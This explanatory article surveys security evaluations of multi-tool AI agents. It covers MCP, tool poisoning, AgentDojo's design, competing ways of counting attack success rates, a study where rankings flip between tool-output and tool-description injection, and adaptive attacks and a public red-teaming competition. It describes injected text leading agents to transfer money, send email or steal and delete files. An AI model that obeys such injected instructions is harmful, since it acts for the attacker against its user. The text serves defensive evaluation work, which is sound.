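# How the architecture of multi-tool AI agents changes the results of security evaluations

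## What a multi-tool agent is made of and what a security score counts

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and read their results before it acts again. A tool is a function, such as reading a file or sending an email. The software around the model, usually called the framework, gives the model each tool's name, description and list of inputs, passes on calls and results, and records the session. Much of the text an agent processes comes from strangers, so researchers test how easily a stranger can get the agent to do what they want. Researchers mostly report the result as a percentage. Two agents built on the same model can get quite different percentages, sometimes because their developers connected the tools differently and sometimes because the testers counted differently.

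### One request through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to "summarise my unread mail and file the invoices". The agent has five tools, which list unread messages, read a message, open an attachment, save a file and send an email. The framework puts the request into the model's prompt, along with the names, descriptions and input definitions of all five tools. The model responds with a call to the listing tool. The framework runs the call and adds the result, say four senders with their subject lines, to the prompt. The model then calls the reading tool for the first message, then the next. When it finds an invoice, it opens the attachment and saves the file to a folder. After about a dozen calls, it writes the summary and stops. The tool that sends email was available throughout, although the task didn't require it.

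Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey, write this loop in symbols. The agent has a tool inventory *D*. At step *t* the model either finishes with an answer or picks a pair (*d*ₜ, *u*ₜ), meaning a tool from *D* and the arguments for it. Running the call does two things:

(*f*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ← Exec(*d*ₜ, *u*ₜ; *s*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the outside world before the call (the mailbox and the folders), *s*ₜ₊₁ is its state afterwards, and *f*ₜ is what the call returns. The model chooses its next action from the history, which holds the request and every earlier action and result, so a sentence that arrived at step two can still affect the choice at step nine. *D* has no subscript because the formula assumes that the inventory stays the same from the first step to the last, which is true of the mail agent but not of many others.

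### Where outsiders' text gets in

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*, a test environment for agents, that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to separate instructions from data. The model receives both the user's request and the body of a stranger's email as text. Prompt injection is text from someone other than the user or operator that the model treats as an instruction. Anyone who knows the user's email address can attempt it here, because the agent will fetch the message by itself. The injection surface is the place where the attacker's text enters the agent.

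Outside text can enter the mail agent's prompt at several points, and the earliest is the tool list. If an outsider wrote one of the five tools, the outsider's text is in the prompt before the model does anything. Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or input definitions instead of in its output. The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term in 2025, according to *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks. The poisoned tool doesn't have to run, because its description can influence what the model does with the other tools, which may be legitimate.

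The tools' results come next. The listing tool returns subject lines that strangers wrote, the reading tool returns whole messages, and the attachment tool returns documents. An invoice may be a scanned image, and *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) treats images as a separate surface, partly because developers may clean and log only text. Even the tool that saves a file returns a confirmation or an error message, worded by whoever runs the tool.

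*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) matches the main attack surfaces to steps in the agent's loop. Text in a tool description affects the model while it plans, text in an input definition affects it while it fills in the arguments of a call, and text in a response affects it while it processes the result. Larger agents have more attack surfaces. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey, adds stored memory, searchable document collections and messages from other agents. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds "skills", which are packaged capabilities that a user installs. A test that plants hostile text only in email bodies gives some information about one of these surfaces but very little about the others.

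### The Model Context Protocol

One developer could have written all five mail tools, but agents increasingly get their tools from other people, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an application list and call the tools that separate programs offer. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, describes it as the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services. The project's own announcement in July 2026 reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

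The protocol has three roles. The host is the application the user has open, for example Claude Desktop. A server is a separate program that offers tools, on the user's machine or on the internet. The host creates a separate client to connect to each server. Clients mainly use two requests. With `tools/list`, a client asks a server for its tools, and the server returns a name, a description and an input definition for each. With `tools/call`, the client sends a tool's name and some arguments, and the server returns a result. The host passes both the tool list and the results to the model.

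Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the current specification, states that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. The full history stays with the host. This protects the user's data from a server that tries to collect it, but it does much less to protect the model from text that servers send, since the descriptions and results from every server reach the same model. A sentence in a calendar server's tool description can affect what the model does with the user's mail, even if the calendar and mail servers have no connection with each other.

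Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that clients validate results before passing them to the model. It requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes about how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. But it also says clients should pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself, which leaves a hostile server another channel to the model. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the protocol does not cover how an application uses the model. Two hosts can both follow MCP while one asks the user before every call and the other never asks, so "tested over MCP" describes a system only partially.

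### Four arrangements, and what a tester can list beforehand

A fixed tool set behind a mediator is the easiest arrangement to test. A mediator is a component outside the model that tool calls must pass through and that can refuse them. For the mail agent, a tester can list all five tool descriptions, every tool whose output may contain a stranger's words, and the calls the mediator should refuse. She can also list all 25 sequences of two calls and all 125 sequences of three. Listing longer sequences soon becomes impractical, since there are about 244 million sequences of twelve calls, ignoring differences in arguments, but the tester still knows what she has left out.

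When a session includes tools from several servers, the tester can list the tools of the servers she picked, but users will pick others. MCP calls for tool names to be unique only within a server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. The specification leaves it to the client to tell them apart, for instance by putting a server identifier in front of the name. Because a list of tool names doesn't show which program a call will reach, the tester also has to record which servers were connected and what the framework does when two tools share a name.

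If the tool list changes while the agent runs, the tester can't list in advance every tool the agent will have. An MCP server may add or withdraw tools and notify clients of the change, and since July 2026 lists carry a hint about how long a client may keep its copy. Some agents also look for tools as they need them. Xu and colleagues describe systems that search a large collection for relevant descriptions, and one, MCP-Zero, in which the agent itself requests tool definitions on demand. Finding or loading tools while the agent runs is called dynamic discovery. For these agents, the tester can state in advance the rule for finding tools and provide a dated copy of the collection searched.

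Such a copy quickly becomes outdated. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), 37.5% of the servers sampled from the public registry never started. The same paper cites Padilla's audit of servers on the internet, in which 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. These figures measure availability rather than attacks, but they suggest that a test repeated a week later may run against a different set of tools.

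In the remaining arrangement, several agents share the work. One agent might read the mail and pass the invoices to another that files them. The tester can list the agents, the tools each one holds and which agents may send messages to which others, but she can't list the messages in advance because models write them during the run. An instruction hidden in an email could reach the filing agent inside the first agent's summary, where nothing marks it as text from an outside sender. Dehghantanha identifies open message channels and weak authentication as the typical preconditions for attacks that spread from agent to agent.

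Real systems mix these arrangements. A team of agents may use several servers whose tool lists change, with a mediator in front of only some of the tools.

### Attack success rate and utility

Two fractions appear in nearly every evaluation:

attack success rate = attempts in which the attacker's goal was reached ÷ attack attempts counted

utility = legitimate tasks completed ÷ legitimate tasks given

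Debenedetti and colleagues measure both benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent solves without an attack, and utility under attack. Each attack test case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, and utility under attack is the share of these cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects. Reports of attack success rates should include utility, because an agent that refuses every task has a perfect security score.

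The word "counted" in the definition does a lot of work. Take an invented evaluation with 100 planned attacks. In 18 the attacker's goal is reached. In 42 the agent runs and the attack fails. In 20 the framework refuses to register the hostile tool, so the model never sees it. Another 12 end in a software error, and 8 don't apply, because the framework can't run that model. The same results give five rates:

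| Counting rule | Successes | Attempts counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only runs in which the model met the attack | 18 | 60 | 30.0% |
| Blocked registrations count as failed attacks | 18 | 80 | 22.5% |
| Blocked registrations and errors count as failed attacks | 18 | 92 | 19.6% |
| Everything planned counts, inapplicable tests included | 18 | 100 | 18.0% |
| Blocked registrations count as failed attacks, errors as successes | 30 | 92 | 32.6% |

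None of these is a mistake. The 30.0% describes how the model behaves once hostile text has reached it, and the 22.5% is closer to what an attacker would achieve against the whole system. It is a mistake, though, to compare a 30.0% from one study with a 19.6% from another and conclude that the second agent is safer.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 configurations (11 frameworks and a plain connection to the model), for a total of 9,720 combinations. They report a success rate of 22.9%, calculated as successes divided by successes plus failures, which leaves out 237 errors and 268 skipped combinations. Counting the errors differently has little effect on the overall rate, which is 22.4% if every error counts as a failed attack and 24.9% if every error counts as a success.

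Pydantic AI's score depends heavily on how blocked attacks are counted. The framework refuses to register two tools with the same name, which stopped 250 of the attacks before any model was involved. The study counts those 250 as resisted, which gives 123 successes in 742 attempts, or 16.6%. Without them the rate is 123 in 492, or 25.0%, which is close to the rates of nine other configurations that score between 23.4% and 26.1%. Someone choosing a framework may well prefer the 16.6% figure, since the refusal did stop those attacks. But a name check won't stop an attacker who picks a new name. The study also did not measure how many ordinary tasks the agents complete without poisoning, so how much the refusals reduce utility is unknown.

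A run recorded as an error can also be one in which a defence worked. Claude Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate in the study, 0.4%, and many of its results are missing because the provider's content filter refused the request before the model produced anything. Counting all of its errors as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but it would wrongly include those refusals. In other evaluations, too few results are missing to matter. Hao and Tan report 31.9% over 2,579 of 2,592 possible runs, and the 13 missing runs would change that figure by less than half a percentage point, whatever their outcomes.

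An attack success rate depends on which events count as successes as well as on what goes in the denominator. Shaikh and Montaruli count 2,113 successes. In 255 of them, a planted secret verifiably arrived at a server the researchers controlled, and in another 487 that server logged a request without the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the evidence is a tool call that the agent sent. If only verified thefts counted, the overall rate would drop from 22.9% to 2.8%. That would be too strict for this set-up, because many of the calls went to imitation tools that record a request and never forward it, so the secret could not arrive. Still, a success rate based only on secrets that arrived measures a different event from one that also includes sent calls.

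Where researchers can inspect a mailbox or a server log, they can settle success by a fixed check. Where they can't, a person or another model has to judge, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what this does to the result. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. The rate one should expect to measure is

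TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one system, the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. On the other, it recognises 76% of successful attacks and miscounts 16% of failed ones, which gives 46%. The measured rates differ by 14 points even though the systems are equally vulnerable.

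Chouldechova and colleagues also object to the name "attack success rate," because many studies report the share of attack goals reached, with several tries allowed for each goal. Allowing more tries raises the rate. Their examples come from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but the same arithmetic applies to agents.

### Coverage figures and architectural assumptions

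A coverage figure is the share of a stated list that an evaluation tested or a defence protects. The list may hold attack classes, injection surfaces, tool combinations or checkpoints. For example, Shaikh and Montaruli listed 25 classes of attack on MCP and tested 23 of them, or 92%. But 26 of their 45 scenarios go through the tool description, and most of the other classes get only one or two scenarios. Four scenarios, including the one for tools registered during a session, use descriptions that mention the mechanism but never run it, so listing dynamic registration as "tested" would probably mislead a reader.

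For defences, "covered" can mean even less. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compares 49 attacks with 13 defences and counts an attack as covered if a defence is positioned where it could reasonably detect, block or constrain it. The paper says openly that it does not assess whether the defence does so in practice. Its table is useful for finding attacks that none of the defences is positioned to stop, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a product stops, say, 60% of attacks.

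Both kinds of number depend on architectural assumptions, which are what an evaluation takes as given about how the tested system is built. For example, it may assume that the tool list is fixed or that all calls take the same route. Suppose the mail agent scores 5% with its five tools behind a mediator, then loads a sixth tool halfway through a session. Its owner can still learn something from the 5% score only if calls to the new tool also pass through the mediator and the mediator has a rule for them.

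Assumptions about trust can determine whether a weakness counts as a security problem at all. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported a weakness in AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, Microsoft rejected the report, saying that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server and that AutoGen's documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. But the researchers' threat model assumes that the user has installed a malicious server.

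## AgentDojo, and the same attack moved from tool outputs to tool descriptions

AgentDojo is close to the simplest of the four arrangements, an agent with a fixed set of tools, although its basic version has no mediator. Many later studies build on it, and governments use it too. The US standards agency NIST, for example, ran it on agents powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentDojo's attacks are always in tool outputs. In 2026, researchers at the University of Dhaka put the attack text in a tool's description instead, and the ranking reversed for almost half of the pairs of models they compared.

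### Four suites and 629 cases

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) has four simulated settings, called suites. Each suite has its own tools, made-up starting data such as an inbox or a list of bank transactions, and two sets of tasks. User tasks are ordinary requests, and injection tasks are things an attacker might want. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite, and each pair is one security case.

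| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, cars) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, and the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account. The suite's data has placeholders where an outsider's text could plausibly appear. For every user task, the developers recorded a sequence of tool calls that solves it. AgentDojo uses that sequence to find the placeholders the agent is likely to read during the task, and fills them with the attack text. When the agent stops, a short program checks whether it did what the user asked, based on its answer and the state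 of the bank before and after. Another program checks whether the attacker's transfer went through.

Debenedetti and colleagues preferred programs to a model as judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. AgentDojo can also give the agent an injection task as an ordinary request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this as a baseline for what the agent could achieve under the best conditions. The baseline is useful because a weak model can look safe. In the 2024 tests, Command R+ carried out the attacker's goal in only 0.95% of cases, but it also solved only 25.4% of the user tasks without an attack.

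GPT-4o solved 69.0% of the user tasks when there was no attack, and attackers achieved their goal in 47.7% of the security cases. The rate was 92% in the Slack suite, perhaps because attackers there control a large part of what the tools return. The wording of the attack mattered even more. Three other phrasings of the same goals succeeded only 3.7% to 5.7% of the time.

### What the design takes as given

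AgentDojo puts the documentation for every tool in the suite into the prompt at the start of a session, and the list doesn't change. The benchmark's developers wrote the tools, so the descriptions can be trusted. An attacker can inject text only into the data that tools return. Each session has a single user task. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this excludes attacks in which the attacker uses injected text to tell the agent to wait until a later request gives it the right tools.

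These assumptions are reasonable for a company that writes its own tools and lets an agent read mail from strangers. They are much less reasonable when the user installs tools that strangers wrote, because the author of a tool also writes its description.

The benchmark has also grown since 2024. *agentdojo inspect*, a US government extension, added a separate environment in which the agent can use a terminal, as well as workspace attacks that steal data in bulk. Those attacks are now part of the main benchmark. The workspace suite now has 14 injection tasks instead of 6, which raises its number of cases from 240 to 560 and the benchmark's total to more than 900.

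Even a score on a named benchmark can therefore be ambiguous. Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of evaluations, includes a reimplementation of AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.). GPT-4o's attack success rate is 31.4% in this version and 47.7% on the original leaderboard, though its utility without attacks is almost the same (68.8% and 69.1%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attack success rate is slightly higher in the reimplementation, at 8.5% compared with 7.3%. The reimplementation uses a later version of the tasks and its own agent loop, and either could explain the differences. The larger workspace suite probably accounts for some of GPT-4o's drop, since attacks tend to succeed less often in that suite than in the others.

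### The same text in two places

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that looks safer than another when attacked through tool outputs still looks safer when attacked through tool descriptions. The study ran 13 models from six providers on all four AgentDojo suites, for a total of 52 combinations of model and suite.

For each pair of user task and injection task, the attacker controlled one of the agent's tools. In one run, the researchers added the attack text to the end of that tool's output. In the other, they added the same text, byte for byte, to the end of the tool's description. The user's request, the attacker's goal, the available tools, the agent loop and the success check stayed the same. The researchers set every model's temperature to zero, which minimizes variation in its choices between runs. The success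 check used the final state and the record of tool calls. Three of the banking checks missed attacks that reached their goal by an unexpected route, so the researchers corrected them and applied the corrections to both conditions.

This is a much cleaner comparison than one between separate studies of output and description attacks, where the wording would also differ. But moving the text also changes when and how often the model sees it. A description is in the prompt at every turn, before the model has chosen a tool, while an output reaches the model only if it calls the tool. A low score on outputs may therefore mean that the model ignored the text or that it never fetched it. The attack text also presents the attacker's goal as a step to complete before relying on the tool, which fits a description better than a result the tool has already returned.

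The attacker is also stronger than in the original AgentDojo, because the experiment gives them a tool of their own in both conditions. Someone who can only email the user can get text into a tool's output but can't rewrite the mail tool's description. If all of an agent's tools come from trusted developers, an attacker would have to compromise one of those developers before attacking through a tool description.

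### Worst-surface risk and ranking inversion

Write out(*m*, *s*) for the attack success rate of model *m* in suite *s* when the text is in the output, and desc(*m*, *s*) for the rate when it is in the description. Sakib and colleagues define the worst-surface risk as the larger of the two:

*R*(*m*, *s*) = max( out(*m*, *s*), desc(*m*, *s*) )

Averaging over the four suites gives out(*m*), desc(*m*) and *R*(*m*) for each model. The underestimate is what a test of outputs alone would miss:

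*E*(*m*) = *R*(*m*) − out(*m*)

A ranking inversion occurs when two models, *a* and *b*, swap places between the surfaces:

*I*(*a*, *b*) = 1 if sign( out(*a*) − out(*b*) ) ≠ sign( desc(*a*) − desc(*b*) ), and 0 otherwise

The 13 models form 78 pairs (13 × 12 / 2), and the inversion rate is the share of those pairs for which *I* equals 1. The table gives each model's average over the four suites, with the models safest against attacks in tool outputs at the top.

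| Model | Outputs (%) | Descriptions (%) | Underestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8 | 74.6 | 65.8 |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6 | 19.7 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 32.0 | 33.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4 | 44.6 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 48.5 | 31.1 | 3.1 |
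| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 27.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6 | 53.6 | 0.0 |

The underestimate can be larger than the gap between a model's two averages because the maximum uses the worse surface in each suite. Qwen3-32B's averages are almost equal, but it is more vulnerable to attacks through tool descriptions in banking and workspace, and to attacks through tool outputs in Slack and travel.

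### Which model looks safer

Thirty-five of the 78 pairs reverse, or 44.9%. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half of the pairs would reverse, so knowing which of two models did better on outputs helps very little in predicting which will do better on descriptions. The reversal rate ranges from 38.5% in the travel suite to 57.7% in the workspace suite.

Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 show the most dramatic reversal. When the attack text is in tool outputs, it succeeds 8.8% of the time against Gemini-3-Flash and 54.9% against GPT-4.1. When it is in tool descriptions, the rates are 74.6% and 6.8%. A developer looking for the more resistant of the two would choose Gemini-3-Flash based on the first test and GPT-4.1 based on the second. In the Slack suite alone, moving the text from outputs to descriptions lowers the success rate against GPT-4.1 from 96% to 4% and raises it against Gemini-3-Flash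 from 20% to 98.1%.

GPT-5.4 is perhaps the more worrying case. None of the 403 attacks through tool outputs succeeded, but the same text in tool descriptions succeeded 18.1% of the time in banking, 28.6% in Slack, 30.4% in workspace and 40.5% in travel.

Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 account for 16 of the 35 reversals. Gemini-3-Flash changes places with 11 of the other 12 models, and GPT-5.4 with 5. Without these two, the instability is weaker, but 19 of the 55 pairs among the remaining 11 models (34.5%) still reverse.

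The inversion rate also counts every swap in ranking equally, however small the gap between the two models. Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small are effectively tied when the attack comes through tool outputs, with success rates about a fifth of a percentage point apart, so their swap doesn't show that each model resists a different attack better. They differ widely when the attack comes through tool descriptions, where it succeeds 4.7% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B and 33.7% against Mistral-Small.

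The sample sizes add to the uncertainty. Five models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, have 403 matched task pairs per surface, and the other eight have 175. In the Slack suite those eight models have only 25 pairs each, so a single attack moves the rate by four points. Comparing a model with 403 pairs to one with 175 partly compares different tasks, but the gap between a model's own two scores is unaffected because both surfaces use the same pairs. Sakib and colleagues give a 95% interval of 39.7% to 52.6% for the inversion rate in the main text and a wider one, 33.3% to 57.7%, in the appendix. Even at the lowest of these figures, a third of the pairs would reverse.

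The average attack success rate was higher on tool outputs (37.5%) than on tool descriptions (31.5%), so descriptions are not the more dangerous surface across the board. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to all 6,830 attack attempts, with terms for the model, the suite, the attacker's goal and the surface. Letting the effect of the surface differ between models greatly improved the fit (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,036.4 for 12 extra parameters in the main text, though the appendix reports 1,351.5 for 26). The exact significance level deserves little weight because the same tasks recur across attempts, but the effect is clear without the test, since the gap between surfaces is 50 points or more in opposite directions for different models. A model's vulnerability varied even more with the attacker's goal (the injection task) than with the surface.

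It is unclear why the models differ so much. Developers may have trained some newer models to resist hostile tool outputs, which the established benchmarks test, and focused less on tool descriptions. That would explain the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, but not for Qwen3.5-Flash, also a 2026 model, which is more vulnerable through outputs.

### How much a test of outputs misses

Although the ranking changes, a test of outputs doesn't badly understate the danger for most models in the experiment. The average underestimate is 9.1 points, but the median is 1.4. Without Gemini-3-Flash, the average falls to 4.4 points, and without GPT-5.4 as well, it falls to 2.1.

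Even the 2.1 points may be too high, because the larger of two noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value. Suppose the true success rate of attacks on a model is 50% on both surfaces, and a tester measures each surface with 45 independent runs. The higher result would exceed 50% by about four points on average. The paired design should make this effect smaller here, but the effect probably still accounts for some of what remains after excluding the two extreme models.

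The 9.1-point average has a wide interval, from 1.6 to 21.1 points when resampling by model, as expected when two of the 13 models account for most of the total. These results don't provide a single number that can be added to a published AgentDojo score to account for description attacks. The right correction is zero for five of the models and 65.8 points for Gemini-3-Flash.

The models that looked best also have the largest corrections. Only GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash stayed below 10% on outputs, and both are far above 10% on descriptions. If the limit for calling a model safe is 20%, Ministral-3B also qualifies on outputs, and it is the only one of the three that stays below 20% on descriptions too. Three models are too few to support a general rule, but they show that a low score on outputs can't replace a test of descriptions.

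### Predicting the weaker surface

Testing everything through both surfaces costs money, so it would help to know in advance which one to test. Sakib and colleagues tried a rule for choosing. For each model, they set one suite aside, found which surface had the higher average attack success rate in the other three, and attacked the suite they had set aside through that surface only. Repeating this for every model and suite gives 52 predictions.

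The rule picked the weaker surface in 40 of the 52 cases, or 76.9%. The attacks it chose succeeded 44.0% of the time. Always attacking through outputs gives 37.5%, and always picking the weaker surface would give 46.5%, so the rule achieves roughly 72% of the possible improvement.

But always guessing "outputs" would be right in 34 of the 52 cases (65.4%), if the three ties count in its favour, so the rule's accuracy looks less impressive by comparison. When the researchers resampled whole models, the interval for the rule's accuracy was 59.6% to 92.3%, which includes that baseline. The interval for the gain of 6.6 points was −1.5 to 18.2, which includes zero.

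The rates for individual suites show that the large gain comes from Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. Descriptions are the weaker surface for both models in all four suites, so the rule always picks correctly for them. For the other 11 models, the rule does about 0.9 points worse on average than always attacking through outputs. It picks the wrong surface all four times for Qwen3-32B because that model's weaker surface changes from suite to suite. The experiment suggests that a model that is much more vulnerable through one surface tends to stay that way across different kinds of tasks. It provides no evidence that past suites are a useful guide for models with a small difference between surfaces.

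Results from other models by the same developer are of some use in choosing which surface to attack. When the researchers chose the surface from those results, the attacks succeeded 41.7% of the time, about four points better than always using outputs. When they had only results from other developers' models, the rate was 30.5%, seven points worse than always using outputs. Trying five task pairs on both surfaces and then using whichever surface did better reached 44.1%, about the same as the rule that needed results from three whole suites. For someone evaluating a new agent, a small test of both surfaces is therefore probably a better guide than older scores.

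### One attack text, one kind of agent

All the main results come from a single template, into which the researchers inserted each attacker's goal. This is a serious limitation, because AgentDojo's own results for GPT-4o varied about tenfold with the phrasing. Sakib and colleagues removed parts of the template one at a time and tested the shortened versions on models that are especially vulnerable to attacks in tool descriptions. The full text succeeded 42.2% of the time, the shortened versions 46.7% to 58.3%, and the attacker's goal alone 21.7%. So the weakness of those models doesn't depend on one particular phrase. But the researchers tested these variants only in descriptions, so it is unknown whether a differently worded attack would reverse the order of the same pairs of models, or of as many pairs.

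The attack's success also depends on which tool carries the text. In a further test on descriptions, poisoning a single tool succeeded 66.7% of the time when the tool was relevant to the user's task and 25.0% of the time when it was irrelevant. Placing the text in both the output and the description didn't reliably help the attacker. Across eight combinations of model and suite, the double attack did at least as well as the better of the two single-surface attacks in four and worse in the other four.

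To test whether the effect was specific to AgentDojo, the researchers wrote four small scenarios outside it, such as redirecting a payment and deleting a file, and ran four of the models five times on each scenario and attack surface. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash again succeeded only through tool descriptions (100%, against 0% through outputs). GPT-4.1 was again more vulnerable through outputs (100%) than through descriptions (50%), and attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded 65% of the time through each. Llama-3.3-70B had been more vulnerable through outputs in AgentDojo (32.3%, against 4.7% through descriptions), but in the new scenarios it was more vulnerable through descriptions (75%, against 25% through outputs).

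Sakib and colleagues treat this as a qualitative replication, which is convincing for Gemini-3-Flash. The Llama-3.3-70B result fits less well, but it could easily come from one or two unusual scenarios, because the test used only 20 runs per surface, repeating four scenarios at temperature zero. If the result is real, which surface is weaker depends on the set-up as well as the model, and a label such as "weak on outputs" may not carry over from a benchmark to a product.

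The experiment also tested only two of an agent's possible attack surfaces, tool outputs and tool descriptions. It didn't cover input definitions, images, stored memory or messages from other agents. It didn't vary the framework either, though Shaikh and Montaruli did in their tests of tool poisoning.

### Defences on both surfaces

Sakib and colleagues also tested three defences that come with AgentDojo. The first repeats the user's request after every tool call to remind the model of its task. The second, a form of "spotlighting", puts markers around each tool output and tells the model not to obey anything between them. The third is a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model chooses the tools that the user's task seems to need, and the agent gets only those.

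In the original AgentDojo tests on GPT-4o, all the attacks came through tool outputs. Repeating the request lowered the attack success rate from 47.7% to 27.8% and raised utility under attack from 50.0% to 67.3%. The tool filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5% and raised utility under attack to 56.3%. The 2026 test used three models on the banking suite and measured attacks through both tool outputs and tool descriptions, along with utility when there was no attack.

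| Defence | Attack success, outputs | Attack success, descriptions | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request cut successful attacks through tool outputs by more than two fifths but didn't reduce those through tool descriptions. The success rate for descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%, too small a change to show that the defence makes matters worse. Spotlighting barely helped against either kind of attack. The paper's introduction describes both defences as substantially reducing attacks through outputs, but spotlighting reduced them by only 0.7 points in this test. Spotlighting puts markers only around tool outputs, which explains why it did little against attacks through descriptions.

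The utility figures rest on few tasks. The percentages are consistent with 48 runs, the total for three models each running 16 banking tasks. If so, the undefended agents completed the task in 31 runs and the agents with repeated requests in 35, a difference that could well be due to chance. The drop to 13 runs with the tool filter is much harder to explain by chance.

The filter's two zeros are therefore hard to interpret. The filter may have stopped attacks by removing the attacker's tool along with its description, as an owner would want. It may also have removed the tools that the attacker's goal required, and the drop in utility suggests that it often removed tools the user needed as well. A less strict filter would restore some of the lost tasks but would probably let some attacks succeed. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's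 request are also enough to carry out the attack. They add that the filter fails when the tools can't be chosen in advance, for instance because the result of one call determines the agent's next step.

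## A public competition and the number of attempts an attacker gets

The AgentDojo scores so far come from prewritten attack texts, which each agent received once per case. Real attackers can rewrite a text that fails, and they can often send the same text again. Rewriting and resending both raise the attack success rate even when the agent stays the same, so a score depends on how hard the attacker tried as well as on how the developers connected the tools.

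### From 11% to 81% against the same agent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured both effects on AgentDojo. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on an agent powered by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on the benchmark. In the workspace suite, AgentDojo's strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace user tasks and tested them on user tasks they had held back, so they couldn't tailor the attacks to the requests in the test. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

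That 70-point gain is larger than the average gap between tool outputs and tool descriptions for any of the 13 models in the University of Dhaka study, although that study tested different models and covered all four suites. The new attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo suites, which suggests an attacker doesn't need to know much about an agent's particular tools.

To test the effect of repeated attempts, CAISI took five injection tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average, with large differences between tasks. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

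Surprisingly, the average didn't rise further. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures would be less than one in a billion. Even an attack that works one time in ten would succeed at least once in 25 attempts 93% of the time. So most of the remaining 20% must come from cases in which the attack almost never works.

### 464 attackers and 13 models

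A few government red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) can try only a limited number of ideas. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants saw the models only under random pseudonyms, so they couldn't deliberately favor one company.

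Each scenario began with a prepared conversation in which the agent had already started on a user's request. The participant filled a gap in one piece of outside data, such as an email, a file or a web page, and the agent then took one turn, which could include several tool calls. Participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to make the agent take.

Few real attackers know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. This seems too strong, because the rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a small number of skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. An expert with the same information could do much better than the average.

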